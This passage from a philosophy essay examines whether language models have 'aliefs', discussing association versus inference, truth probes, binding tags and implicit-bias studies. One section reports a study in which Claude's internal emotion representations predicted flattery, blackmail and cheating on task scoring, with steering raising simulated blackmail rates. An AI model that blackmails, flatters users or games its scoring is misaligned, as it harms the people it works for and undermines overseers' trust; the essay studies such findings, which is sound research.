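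Errors do not show that a model only associates. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares models' mistakes with a memory experiment in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many of them later report confidently that the list included "sleep". Association produced that false memory, but nobody concludes from it that people never reason. Models may have made the same sort of mistake when they answered the altered riddles as if they were the famous versions.

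Successes are harder for the associative view to explain, and computer-checked proofs are the best example. By 2026, language models had solved open problems in mathematics, and in some cases a computer had checked that every step of the proof followed by formal rules. The models could not have memorised the proofs, because no one had found them before.

Gottlieb and colleagues answer arguments of this type by pointing out that a system can have an ability that involves inference without making the inference itself. A person's early visual system, for example, has to infer what is out there from ambiguous signals, but the person just sees. Likewise, some part of a model might make inferences that we should not attribute to the whole model.

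This may protect their thesis about what the model as a whole does, but it doesn't help rule out alief. If one part of a model makes inferences and another only completes familiar sequences, the model contains the kind of division that alief requires, whichever part counts as the "thinker".

Defenders of the associative view have a better reply, which appeals to search. A model could propose a huge number of steps by association while the checker throws out the bad ones, in which case the logic would come mostly from the checker. Two tests would help to settle this. One is to measure how often a model's steps are valid before it gets any feedback. The other is to change the names of everything in a proof and see whether the model can still continue it. Rules depend on the form of a statement, so new names should make little difference to a model that follows rules.

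### Can association amount to inference?

Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish a mental process from whatever physically carries it out. Every neural network is associative in the physical sense, because it stores what it has learned as stronger and weaker connections. But they reject the conclusion that a language model can only associate, since its connections could carry out a formal rule, much as neurons do in a person doing algebra.

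Grzankowski and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that models only predict the next word. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" involves predicting a word, but it is also a logical task. A model trained to predict words may still have learned the logic.

The importance of Gottlieb and colleagues' conclusion depends on what inference is. They describe an account by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum on which a transition is inferential only if a formal rule built into the mind produces it because of the structure of the representations. A mind with such rules may still often break them by mistake. On this account, association and inference are separate, so a purely associative model makes no inferences.

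Cameron Buckner disagrees. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, he thinks the simplest inferences are judgements of similarity that grow out of association. His example is lions in the Selous reserve. Lions normally leave giraffes alone because a kick can kill, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness compares what she sees with her past experience, judges that this is one of the safe cases, and hunts. She uses no formal rule, yet she attacks a giraffe in the riverbed that she would avoid on hard ground.

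If Buckner is right, a model could be entirely associative and still make inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues allow that the boundary may not be sharp, but think their main point holds as long as every direct way of changing a model is a form of extinction or counterconditioning. For alief, however, the contrast would become one of degree, between responses that adjust to the circumstances and responses that a cue sets off regardless of them. In the story about the fox and the lazy cat, "cat" would be the flexible response and "dog" the rigid one. Gendler would probably want a sharper division, but this one would still separate some of a model's responses from others.

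### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein consider how to tell whether a language model has beliefs. Betting is a standard way of finding out what people believe, but a model has no use for the winnings. Researchers can, however, see and change everything inside an open model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a representation of truth, something that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set out four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

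Accuracy requires the representation to be correct about settled facts that the model should have learned. Many probes pass on simple material. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that separated true from false statements with 94 per cent accuracy, using activations from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. But an accurate probe may have found something that only correlates with truth, such as being easy to confirm online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested another team's probes on sentences with "not" added. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences.

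Coherence requires a representation to respect logic and stay the same when only the wording changes. If a model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Many representations besides a model's own beliefs are coherent in this way, including representations of what most Westerners believe.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because a representation that took a different form for every topic would be of little use to anyone studying the model. They cite some weak evidence against uniformity from a study in which the direction in a model's activations that separated true from false was different for positive and negative statements about cities.

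Use requires that the model rely on the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. The test is hard to apply widely because a belief can lead to very different behaviour depending on what the model is trying to do.

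In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four requirements. They trained probes on the activations passed between layers and on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

| Requirement | Why it is not enough alone | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Other properties go along with truth | Strong in large models |
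| Coherence | Many things besides belief are coherent | Moderate |
| Uniformity | A uniform representation might track something other than truth | Consistent across subjects when the probes' training data are varied |
| Use | The model's wider aims are unknown | Steering along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour |

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief according to some standard philosophical theories, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet key conditions for having representations, but remain undecided about whether they have beliefs.

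Coherence matters most for alief because Gendler's contrast depends on beliefs that stay the same when a claim is reworded, but the results on coherence are the weakest. A representation that is only moderately coherent may share some of alief's sensitivity to wording. The finding on use is more helpful because it suggests that the representation of truth affects the model's behavior.

### With and without beliefs

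If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, calling an automatic response an alief does not distinguish it from anything else in the model. In the fox story, the model would answer "cat" because of one association and write "dog" because of another, and the slip would only show which association was stronger at the time. A belief-discordant alief would be impossible, since there would be no belief for it to oppose. The model could still have quasi-beliefs, but then the conflict would be between two patterns in its behaviour, both produced by the same kind of state.

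Evidence of belief-like states makes a contrast possible, but it does not refute Gottlieb and colleagues. They focus on how a model moves between representations, and note that association could link even representations with full propositional structure. A model might represent "the fox jumped over a cat" as true and still move to its next thought by association. To count as belief in Gendler's contrast, a state must represent something as true and change when the evidence does. Balcells and colleagues found states that change with the evidence, but these are about strings of letters. The states Schouten and colleagues found are about the world, though irrelevant text also affects them.

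These studies also don't show that automatic responses come from anything other than the belief-like states. A researcher could test this with a truth probe, after checking that the probe handles negation and rewording. She would use it to read the model's representation of "the fox jumped over a dog" just as the model slips and writes "dog". If the model still represents that sentence as false, its answer conflicts with something like a belief, as Gendler's search for her wallet conflicted with what she believed. If it now represents the sentence as true, the familiar words have briefly changed what it believes, and the slip is an ordinary mistake.

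## Is alief a single state, and can a model have it without feelings or a body?

If a probe shows that a model still represents "the fox jumped over a dog" as false when it writes "dog", something other than that representation must have produced the word. Gendler explains a person's slip by a single state that combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Her critics doubt that these three form a single state, and a language model may not have all of them.

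### One state or several

Miyazono's *Aliefs and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* sorts criticism of alief, including that of the philosophers Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino, into two objections. One, the "hodgepodge" objection, is that perception, imagination, emotion, belief and desire can together explain Gendler's cases, so "alief" is at best a name for a mixture of these familiar states.

This works well for some of the cases. On the Skywalk, a visitor sees a drop, feels afraid and wants to stay alive. Gendler also borrows Kendall Walton's example of Charles, who is watching a film about a green slime. When the slime heads towards the camera, Charles shrieks and clutches his chair, though he knows he is in no danger. Imagination seems enough to explain his reaction, since people go to horror films to imagine such things.

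Gendler's wallet example is harder to explain by belief and desire. She saw banknotes and wanted to keep them safe, but that would explain why she reached into her bag only if she also believed her wallet was there, and she didn't. A critic can say that handling cash set off a stored motor routine, a state below the level of the whole person. That is probably right, but a routine that a cue sets off against the person's beliefs is close to what Gendler wanted to add to the list of mental states.

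Nagel raises a different worry about the mixture. Philosophers traditionally separate states that represent how things are from states that move people to act, because the two can vary independently. Two people may both believe there is cake in the kitchen, but only the hungry one gets up. Alief combines both kinds of state. Its parts also seem to cause one another in sequence, since the sight of the drop causes the anxiety and the anxiety causes the hesitation. An explanation that follows those steps might be better than one that cites the whole cluster. Nagel does not think this makes alief useless, because the parts may naturally occur together, and Gendler accepts both styles of explanation.

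Gendler answers the worry about mixture in a footnote, arguing that needing three terms to describe what is in an alief doesn't show that it is made of three states. She suggests that an infant might start with something like "Mama, warmth and comfort, purse lips to drink", and only later build separate beliefs and desires out of such patterns. Beliefs and desires depend on a distinction between how things seem and how they are, which alief largely lacks.

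The footnote rebuts the argument from vocabulary, but it doesn't establish that alief is one state. Even if infants begin with undivided states, those states may have separated by adulthood. Better evidence would come from changing one part and seeing whether the others change, which is difficult in people and much easier in a model whose activations researchers can alter.

The "disunity" objection is that Gendler's cases are too varied to have a single explanation. Vertigo on a glass floor, for example, probably works quite differently from an automatic association about race. Some critics also object to how she separates alief from belief. She ties belief to a norm of rationality and groups the states that fall short of it under "alief". But falling short of a norm doesn't give these states anything psychological in common. Habits and instincts both fall short of it, even though habits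 are learned and instincts are innate.

The charge is only partly fair to Gendler, who also describes aliefs positively, as linked clusters that a situation activates. Nagel treats two features of aliefs as essential. The representation in an alief is not held to a standard of accuracy, and it can lead to behaviour without help from a desire. The first is a failure of the kind the critics have in mind, but the second is a claim about how the state works, and it is open to doubt. Visitors to the Skywalk may simply have a very inflexible desire to stay alive, which the mere appearance of danger can trigger. Because that desire hardly ever varies, its influence would be easy to miss.

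Albahari separates alief from belief by biological function, which gives the category a positive basis but is hard to apply to a system without biology. Miyazono's alternative is easier to apply. It relies on Ruth Millikan's theory that some representations describe the world, some direct behaviour, and some do both at once. Millikan calls the last kind "pushmi-pullyu" representations, such as an alarm call that means both "hawk" and "take cover". On the Skywalk, a single representation would both describe the drop and direct the retreat.

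Miyazono's account answers the hodgepodge objection, since a description and a command don't need to be bundled together if one representation already does both jobs. The reply to the disunity objection is less developed, because Miyazono concentrates on the Skywalk and only suggests extending the account to other cases. The account also has no obvious place for fear, which is an advantage when applying it to a language model, but it may count too many representations as aliefs. Almost any representation in a system trained to predict words both registers something about the context and affects the next word. A model's representation of truth might do so too, and then the account would not separate the model's aliefs from its quasi-beliefs.

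### Emotion-like representations

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) assesses a study in which Anthropic researchers looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations varied with how positive or negative a conversation was, and they predicted whether Claude would flatter users, resort to blackmail or cheat on the scoring of a task.

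The researchers then steered the model, meaning they directly strengthened or weakened its representations. In a simulated corporate scenario, Claude resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time without steering. Strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero.

A state has functional valence if it registers a situation as good or bad and shifts behaviour to match. A felt emotion does this too, but is also an experience. The blackmail figures are evidence of functional valence only, and the Anthropic researchers claim no more than "functional emotions". Goldenberg and Gross think the states fall short even as functional emotions, but they do not object to the lack of feelings, a heartbeat or facial expressions.

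They argue partly that the representations are too consistent to be emotions. In people, the same emotion goes with different brain activity on different occasions, and a meta-analysis of hundreds of neuroimaging studies found no distinct brain region for each emotion. So a stable pattern for fear looks to them like knowledge of what fear is. The comparison is rather loose, because a stable pattern inside one model could still respond flexibly to different situations. The argument is also weaker against alief than against emotion, because aliefs are habitual and people expect habits to be fairly consistent.

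Goldenberg and Gross put more weight on how emotions affect the rest of the mind. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a whole episode. A model's computation has the same fixed structure for every token. They conclude that its emotion representations shift what it writes, as any other feature of the context does, without reorganising how it works.

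The fixed structure does not settle this, because how much a model draws on each part of a text depends on the content. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, the word "not" sharply cut the attention that one component gave to "Spain". This technical kind of attention differs from a person's, but a representation of fear might redirect it in a similar way. A model that reasons in writing can also write more or less before it decides. An experimenter could strengthen "desperate" and check whether the written reasoning gets shorter and which parts of the prompt the model relies on. The results would bear on alief as well as emotion, because Gendler allows for aliefs that consist mainly of heightened or dampened attention.

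The blackmail result offers a candidate for alief's affective part, one that changes behaviour. But blackmail is hardly a familiar routine, and the reported results don't show a conflict with what Claude represented as true. Another of Gendler's footnotes suggests a way to look for such a conflict. She writes that people's emotional reactions are fairly insensitive to whether a scenario is real, imagined, supposed or denied. A researcher could tell a model that there is a fire, ask it to imagine one, or tell it that there is none, and measure its representation of fear each time. If the representation stayed strong after the denial, it would resemble the reaction to the "not poison" label. But a mere concept of fear might also stay active, since every version mentions fire. The researcher would also have to show that the representation changed what the model did, perhaps by making it abandon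 a task it had just called safe.

Steering also bears on whether alief is one state. The researchers altered the emotional part and the behaviour changed as a result, as Nagel's causal sequence predicts. Gendler could reply that changing one part of a linked cluster should change the others too. Reading the model's representation of its situation during the steering would decide between these views. The cluster changes together if the model starts to represent the same scenario as more threatening, but the parts are separable if the behaviour changes and that representation doesn't.

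### A word the model does not write

Gendler requires only that an alief ready a routine, even if the routine is never carried out. A raised probability for a word the model does not write therefore looks like a fair counterpart, if the rise is specific to that word. A probability above zero is not enough evidence by itself, because every token has one.

Suppose a model has read the story about the fox and the lazy cat. The table gives made-up probabilities for the model's next word after three lead-ins.

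| Lead-in | "cat" | "dog" | "pig" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording: "The animal under the fox was a" | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Famous wording: "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Garbled wording | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

If the software always picks the most probable word, the model writes "cat" every time. The famous wording nevertheless makes "dog" 20 times as probable as the plain wording does, and leaves "pig" where it was. The garbled wording makes "dog" 12 times as probable, but it does the same for "pig", so the model is only less sure of its answer. Dividing by the unrelated word separates the two:

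readiness for "dog" = [p(dog) ÷ p(pig) after the test wording] ÷ [p(dog) ÷ p(pig) after the plain wording]

The result is 20 for the famous wording and 1 for the garbled one. If the software instead picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, about one retelling in five will end in "dog", so the readiness makes the slip more likely.

Producing one word is a simpler routine than searching a bag, but producing a longer phrase is closer to it. In the altered riddle about the cowboy, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the first token of the old answer, "Friday is his horse". If each of the next four tokens then has a probability of 0.95, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.16. Once the model has produced the first token, it has a probability of about 0.81 of finishing the phrase, much as a person is likely to finish a practised movement after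 starting it.

The parallel is weaker afterwards. A visitor who keeps walking may stay tense for several minutes, whereas a word the model doesn't choose never enters the text. Later tokens can still draw on activations that the model computed while "dog" was a candidate, so some trace may persist, but a researcher would have to find evidence of it.

Readiness also explains less than it seems to. Gendler quotes William James's principle that representing a movement tends to produce it unless an opposing representation holds it back. The negation results fit this well, because the models repeated "Madrid" when "not" had too weak an effect on the familiar answer, so their responses depended partly on the strength of the opposition. Nagel describes something similar in people with a phobia of spiders, who may refuse a treat if a spider has touched its sealed wrapper. They are as likely as anyone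 else to call the phobia irrational, and they scored much like people without it on several tests of automatic association, including the IAT. The researchers concluded that the difference lay in control. An alief that both groups share cannot explain why only the people with the phobia run away.

### The conscious subject

Gendler mentions consciousness when she comments on the phrase "mental state". She leans towards physicalism, the view that mental states are physical, and says that an alief is a special sort of physical state that occurs in the brain of a conscious subject as a result of experiences the subject or the subject's ancestors had. The same remark appears in her 2007 draft, so it was probably not a careless addition.

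Read literally, Gendler's account excludes any model that isn't conscious. She allows that a person can be unaware of an alief, but that person is still conscious in general. She also accepts less typical aliefs that lack an obvious feeling or motor routine, and aliefs that occur at too low a level to count as representations, but she never says that an alief might lack a conscious subject.

But Gendler's explanations depend little on consciousness. In the wallet case, a cue activates a stored link and the link readies a routine, and neither step requires conscious experience. She also says that nonhuman animals have aliefs. If biologists discovered that some insect was not conscious, their account of its habitual responses would not need to change. Goldenberg and Gross reason similarly about emotion, using the example of a threatened group whose attention narrows and whose decisions speed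 up, although no single body contains the group's fear. The clause about experience is easier to satisfy in a functional sense. A model has never encountered a fox, but its training on the famous sentence about one left a link.

### How much can go

Gendler loosened her own definition between the draft, which calls alief affect-laden and action-generating, and the published paper, which says it is "typically" so. Feeling seems the easiest part to drop, because the wallet case has no obvious feeling in it. Alief doesn't require muscles either, if readying a phrase counts as readying a routine. Only someone who uses "alief" in a functional sense, as Chalmers uses "quasi-belief", can drop consciousness too.

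If every optional feature of alief were dropped at once, only a cluster of linked contents would remain. "Alief" would then mean "association", and "Paris" bringing up "France" would count as one. A sensible definition would keep the features that Nagel treats as essential. The response must persist whatever the model represents as true, and it must arise independently of what the model is trying to do.

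Comparing hungry and full animals is a way to test whether a response depends on aims. Nagel points out that animals with the same information about hidden food behave differently when they are hungry and when they are full, which is hard to explain if alief moves them without desire. Gendler could say that the hungry animal has a different alief, but then she needs a great many aliefs. She could instead say that desire strengthens or weakens an alief, but that brings back the interaction with desire that she wanted to avoid.

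For a model, the experimenter would vary the task, with one prompt asking for an accurate retelling, another asking the model to avoid well-known phrases, and a third inviting it to play on the proverb. If the famous wording made "dog" more likely by about the same amount in all three, the response would not depend on the aim. If it did so only when the proverb was welcome, an ordinary quasi-belief about what the user wanted would explain the effect. Even if a model always aims to continue a text in a likely way, the counterpart of the visitor's inflexible desire to stay alive, that aim cannot explain why one wording produces the slip and another does not, because it is present whether the model writes "cat" or "dog".

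A response that passed this test while the model still represented "dog" as false would have most of what matters in the wallet case, but much less of what matters in the Skywalk case, where fear is a large part of what Gendler set out to explain.

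## Are the automatic responses propositional beliefs after all?

A response that conflicts with what a model represents as true might still come from a belief. People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, and Mandelbaum suspects that such contradictions explain Gendler's cases better than alief does. On his view, someone who hesitates to drink the sugar water believes that it is harmless and also believes, unconsciously, that it contains cyanide.

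### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum's *Against Alief* starts from an ambiguity in Gendler's phrase "associatively linked". She may mean only that a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act are linked, in which case the representation could be a complete proposition, such as "this bottle holds poison". Or she may mean that the representation is itself only a set of linked ideas, such as "cyanide" and "dangerous", with no propositional structure. Gendler allows for both, and Mandelbaum argues that both raise problems.

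If aliefs can have propositional content, Mandelbaum sees nothing in Gendler's definition that separates them from familiar states. The belief that there is a tiger in my bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run. Even the concept of a penguin makes people quicker to say "penguin" and to spot one. He cites research from Michael Tarr's laboratory suggesting that every concept carries a faint positive or negative feeling, which might help someone choose a coffee mug without deliberating, though he admits the evidence is still thin. Beliefs can also be unconscious, and a rumbling stomach can trigger one.

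The philosophers Glüer and Wikforss raise a similar dilemma about action. If alief explains intentional actions in the way beliefs do, it is hard to distinguish from an irrational belief. If it works very differently, neither the explanation nor the action looks intentional. Gendler could probably accept the second option in the wallet case, since she did not exactly decide to search her bag. That option is even easier to accept for a language model, because nobody needs to claim that writing "dog" was an intentional action.

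### Why the bottle and not the window?

Alternatively, aliefs might contain only linked ideas. Gendler describes the alief in Rozin's experiment as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Mandelbaum objects that if these three ideas just come to mind one after another, nothing connects them with the bottle rather than the window. A mental picture of the bottle would only add a fourth idea to the series. To fear the right thing, the participant has to think something like "that is cyanide", which is a proposition. Mandelbaum calls this the binding argument.

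He contrasts the bottle with the experiment in which holding a warm cup supposedly made people friendlier in general, not just towards the cup. Later researchers could not reproduce that result, but a bad mood illustrates the same point, since it can make a person irritable with everyone.

Mandelbaum's own example of an association seems to count against the argument. A woman who was sick after eating lutefisk feels ill when she smells lutefisk but not when she sees a window, yet he treats her nausea as associative. The smell both causes the nausea and determines what it is directed at. A visible label on a bottle could likewise cause a response and direct it at the bottle.

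The glasses are harder to explain in this way, because the labels were on the bottles. To hesitate over the right glass, a participant had to keep track of which powder went where. She could do that with an ordinary, true belief that this glass contains sugar from the bottle marked "cyanide". Thinking about the glass would bring the label to mind, and the label would make her uneasy. The belief would bind the label to the glass, so the alief would need no structure of its own. Mandelbaum considers this kind of reply only to his other argument, about inference, but I think it works better here, because the participant's true beliefs already contain everything needed to bind the two.

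### Washing off the celebrity

People can draw conclusions from a proposition but not from a chain of ideas. Mandelbaum argues that the supposed aliefs do lead to conclusions. For example, a participant would probably predict that other people would also avoid the bottle marked "cyanide". Her stated beliefs do not support that prediction, since she believes that neither bottle contains poison and that everyone else in the experiment knows this.

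She could, however, make the prediction by imagining how she would feel in their place. To avoid this problem, Mandelbaum turns to a study by George Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom. People will pay extra for clothes that a celebrity they admire has worn, but much less extra if they learn that the clothes have since been washed. In Mandelbaum's explanation, a fan of George Clooney unconsciously thinks that a bandana he wore contains something of him. She knows that washing removes things from cloth, so she infers that it has removed this too. A negative association with washing cannot explain the lower price, because people generally like clean clothes.

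A defender of alief can give a simpler explanation. When the fan learns that the bandana has been washed, she pictures a clean piece of cloth instead of something that was recently around Clooney's neck, and the new picture has weaker links to him. She does make an inference about the washing, but it takes place among her ordinary beliefs and only changes what triggers the alief.

The murderer's sweater in the surveys by Rozin and colleagues is also hard for Mandelbaum to explain. Most of the people who rated it found it unpleasant to wear even though it had been laundered. If people unconsciously reason that washing removes a wearer's essence, far fewer should have objected. Mandelbaum could reply that people think evil is harder to wash out than fame. That may be true, but a theory is difficult to test if its defenders can add an unconscious belief to explain each result.

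### The case from implicit bias

In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, Mandelbaum (2014) defends a similar view of the automatic attitudes that the IAT measures. He thinks that a person with an automatic racial bias has an unconscious belief, such as "Black men are dangerous". Most psychologists instead regard these attitudes as associations. According to *Implicit Bias* (2018), this means that concepts and feelings form a network in which each activates the others, but no part attributes anything to anything else, so the network cannot be true or false.

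Mandelbaum warns against inferring the structure of an attitude from how somebody learned it. In a probably invented story, B. F. Skinner's students shuffled their papers whenever he wrote on the right side of the board. Skinner could have learned from this pairing to link two complete thoughts, "I am writing on the right" and "the students are restless". The better test is what changes the attitude. According to Mandelbaum, only extinction and counterconditioning can change an association, so an attitude that responds to argument is not an association.

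Some of Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from an experiment by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues. They taught participants to like or dislike a stranger in a photograph, then told them whether that stranger liked a second stranger. Participants automatically liked people whom a disliked person disliked. If these responses were only associative, two negative associations should add up to a stronger negative one. Mandelbaum notes that suppressing one of them would not explain the result either, since this could remove a dislike but not create a liking.

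In another study, Briñol and colleagues gave participants either strong arguments for hiring Black professors, such as that class sizes would fall, or weak ones, such as that the university would look trendy. Both versions mentioned the professors equally often and in positive terms, but only the strong arguments improved participants' scores on a racial IAT.

Aiden Gregg and colleagues invented two tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. Some participants went through 240 rounds in which one tribe's name appeared with words like "barbaric" and the other's with words like "benevolent". Others were only asked to suppose that one tribe was savage and the other peaceful. Both groups showed equally strong biases on an IAT. Telling people that a new tribe was equivalent to the Niffites also transferred the bias to the new tribe.

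These experiments make it hard to maintain that automatic attitudes change only through repetition, but they do not show that the attitudes are beliefs. Alex Madva, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias*, argues that associative states can also form and change quickly. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, argues that if methods other than conditioning work on implicit bias, the standard associative view and Mandelbaum's are both false. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, thinks that the state behind a biased response is a mental image rather than a proposition or a mere association.

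An attitude could also have propositional structure without being a belief. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, a post on a philosophy blog, accepts Mandelbaum's point that implicit attitudes support something like inference, but denies that they make the systematic and predictable difference to behaviour that beliefs make. This leaves room for an alief, in Gendler's sense, whose content is a proposition.

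The experiment with the tribes also produced a result that fits Mandelbaum's view less well. A single supposition had created the participants' bias, but when they had to suppose that the two tribes were the other way round, the bias weakened without reversing. Mandelbaum explains the remaining bias by suggesting that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, so someone may have many copies of the same belief, and correcting one leaves the others in place. That is possible, but almost any persistent reaction could then count as an uncorrected copy.

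### Do ordinary beliefs and desires suffice?

Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that commonplace beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. The first sugar-bottle experiment may be one. The two drinks were the same, so a participant lost nothing by taking the one with the nicer label, and a mild wish to avoid an unpleasant word would be enough to explain the choice. The wallet case is harder to explain this way because searching the bag served no purpose, given what Gendler believed. Kwong's claim covers many cases but not all, so a few good examples could still justify alief.

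In his 2016 article *Believe It or Not* (unrelated to the study of invented documents with the same title), J. Robert Thompson asks when psychology needs a new kind of belief-like state. He distinguishes considered judgements from both explicit beliefs, which a person can report at once, and implicit beliefs, which take more effort to bring to mind. A person's professed judgement can conflict with an implicit belief, but he thinks such a conflict is not mysterious enough by itself to call for a new category.

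In language models too, a gap between the stated position and the automatic response could just be a gap between two quasi-beliefs, one that direct questions bring out and another that the model draws on elsewhere. To count as an alief, the second state has to work differently from a quasi-belief.

### How alief could survive

*Against Alief* ends by suggesting what that difference might be. Mandelbaum borrows a test from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that members of a natural kind share many scientifically interesting properties besides the ones that define the kind. Mandelbaum argues that Gendler's examples do not yet pass this test, because a single part of the alief explains each response and combining the parts explains nothing more. On the Skywalk, for example, the feeling explains the fear, and the readiness to move explains the urge to step back.

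Mandelbaum thinks the best candidate for a further property is resistance to evidence. This would be interesting only if the content were propositional. A link between "cyanide" and "danger" is unaffected by evidence only because there is nothing in it for evidence to contradict, but evidence could contradict a state with the content "this glass is poisoned". He says sceptics would have good reason to accept robust aliefs if such a state remained after the evidence had changed the person's beliefs, and only something like habit could remove it.

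Beliefs often resist evidence too. Some members of doomsday cults become more confident after the predicted day passes. So a fair test would compare automatic responses with a belief the person has little stake in, which one piece of news can normally change. The experiment with the tribes nearly does this, but its participants only supposed that the tribes were reversed, without being given evidence. An experimenter could tell them that she had mixed up the two names, check that they believe her, and then repeat the IAT.

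### How models connect facts with individuals

Experiments on language models could draw on both of Mandelbaum's arguments. The binding argument depends on whether a response attaches to the right individual, so it helps to know how a model tracks which facts belong to which individual. If a text says that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand, the model has to answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob is, although "Paris" fits the general subject just as well.

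Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve this problem with something like matching tags. Each tag is a list of numbers that the model adds to its activations for a word:

activations for "Alice" = representation of Alice + first name tag

activations for "France" = representation of France + first country tag

"Bob" and "Thailand" get the second tags. When a question mentions Bob, the model selects the country whose tag corresponds to his. To test this, the researchers swapped the tags on the two countries inside LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, without changing the text. The model then answered as if Alice lived in Thailand. Its accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the tags on the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Adding random numbers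 of the same size made almost no difference.

The method was more reliable in larger models, and tags from one task could partly work in another. In a version with three people, where guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy, tags taken from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent, against 88 per cent for tags from the task itself. The model used a different mechanism for one type of question. Feng and Steinhardt use "believes" for what the model's answers imply, and say they are not claiming it has beliefs as people do.

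*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of a model's activations records the order in which people and things appear, and that this order affects which ones the model connects. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that using position to make these connections works well at the beginning and end of a text but poorly in the middle. Models make up for this with two other mechanisms that give a sharper signal.

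So models can do what Mandelbaum thinks a bare series of ideas cannot. But matching tags don't amount to a proposition. If "Alice" and "France" have matching tags, the match alone doesn't show whether Alice lives in France, was born there or wants to leave. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in the activations that is closer to a full proposition, because it tracks the relation as well as the individual. The pattern kept roughly the same shape when the researchers altered the text.

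### Does an automatic response find the right person?

None of these experiments tests whether automatic responses make use of binding. The semantic leakage prompts offer an easy way to check. Suppose a prompt reads, "Ann likes koalas. Ben likes trains. They both ordered dinner." The experimenter asks in separate conversations what each of them ordered, and computes:

binding score = p("eucalyptus" | question about Ann) − p("eucalyptus" | question about Ben)

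Both versions contain the word "koalas", so the score should be about zero if the word only affects the conversation as a whole, as a mood affects everything a person does. A clearly positive score would mean that the response is tied to Ann. The experimenter should also swap the order of the names, in case the model favours whoever comes first.

A score near zero would count against the propositional reading. A positive score would support it less than it seems to, because the model could use its tags to retrieve the fact that Ann likes koalas and then move from "koalas" to "eucalyptus" by association. Similarly, in the reply about the sugar water, an ordinary belief identifies the glass and an association produces the unease.

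### Reading statements from a model's activations

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding to read whole statements from a model. Some of their probes detect names, countries, foods and jobs in the activations. A separate measure compares the tags and pairs each country, food or job with the name it matches best. For "Alice lives in Laos", the result is LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The LivesIn relation comes from the design, since a country in this small world can only be somebody's home.

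The model was Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, and each text contained six facts about two people. The probes recovered all six facts for 97 per cent of simple texts, 55 per cent of short stories and 26 per cent of stories translated into Spanish. Many of the incomplete results were nearly right. With three people, the measure could not clearly separate the second from the third.

The researchers then looked for cases where the model's answers contradict what it represents. When they began the simple texts with "Always answer the opposite", the model got all six facts right for only 7 per cent of the texts, while the probes still got all six right for 98 per cent. The answers clearly diverged from the representations, but this is not a case of alief, because the model was following an instruction.

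Their test of gender bias is closer to one. A text might state that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The model then has to complete "The gender of the CEO is". The researchers compared the model's answers with the readings of a probe, which measured whether the model's activations connected "CEO" more strongly with "male" or with "female". Both the answers and the probe were more accurate when the facts fitted the stereotype, but the probe was significantly less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model connects the facts and how it then answers from them.

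These two effects have different implications for alief. If a model internally connects "CEO" with "male", it has misread the text, and its wrong answer expresses something like a false belief. A model that connects "CEO" with "female" but still answers "male" closely resembles the earlier case where a probe classifies "the fox jumped over a dog" as false while the model writes "dog". This is the nearest published example, though the study reports average accuracies, not individual slips, and the model is small and old.

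The result still doesn't show that the biased response has propositional content. The question contains "CEO", so a link between the words "CEO" and "male" would be enough to produce the response. A better test would give the two people neutral names and ask for "the gender of Sam". The model would then have to work out that Sam is the CEO before the stereotype could affect its answer.

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) adds that probes on several newer models could usually predict whether the model would choose a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown". The few probes that did poorly were all in the earliest layers. Written reasoning generally made the answer harder to predict in two of the models. The bias is therefore present in the activations before the model answers, but a probe that predicts a biased choice could be detecting either a proposition or a strong association.

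### Training a model on reactions

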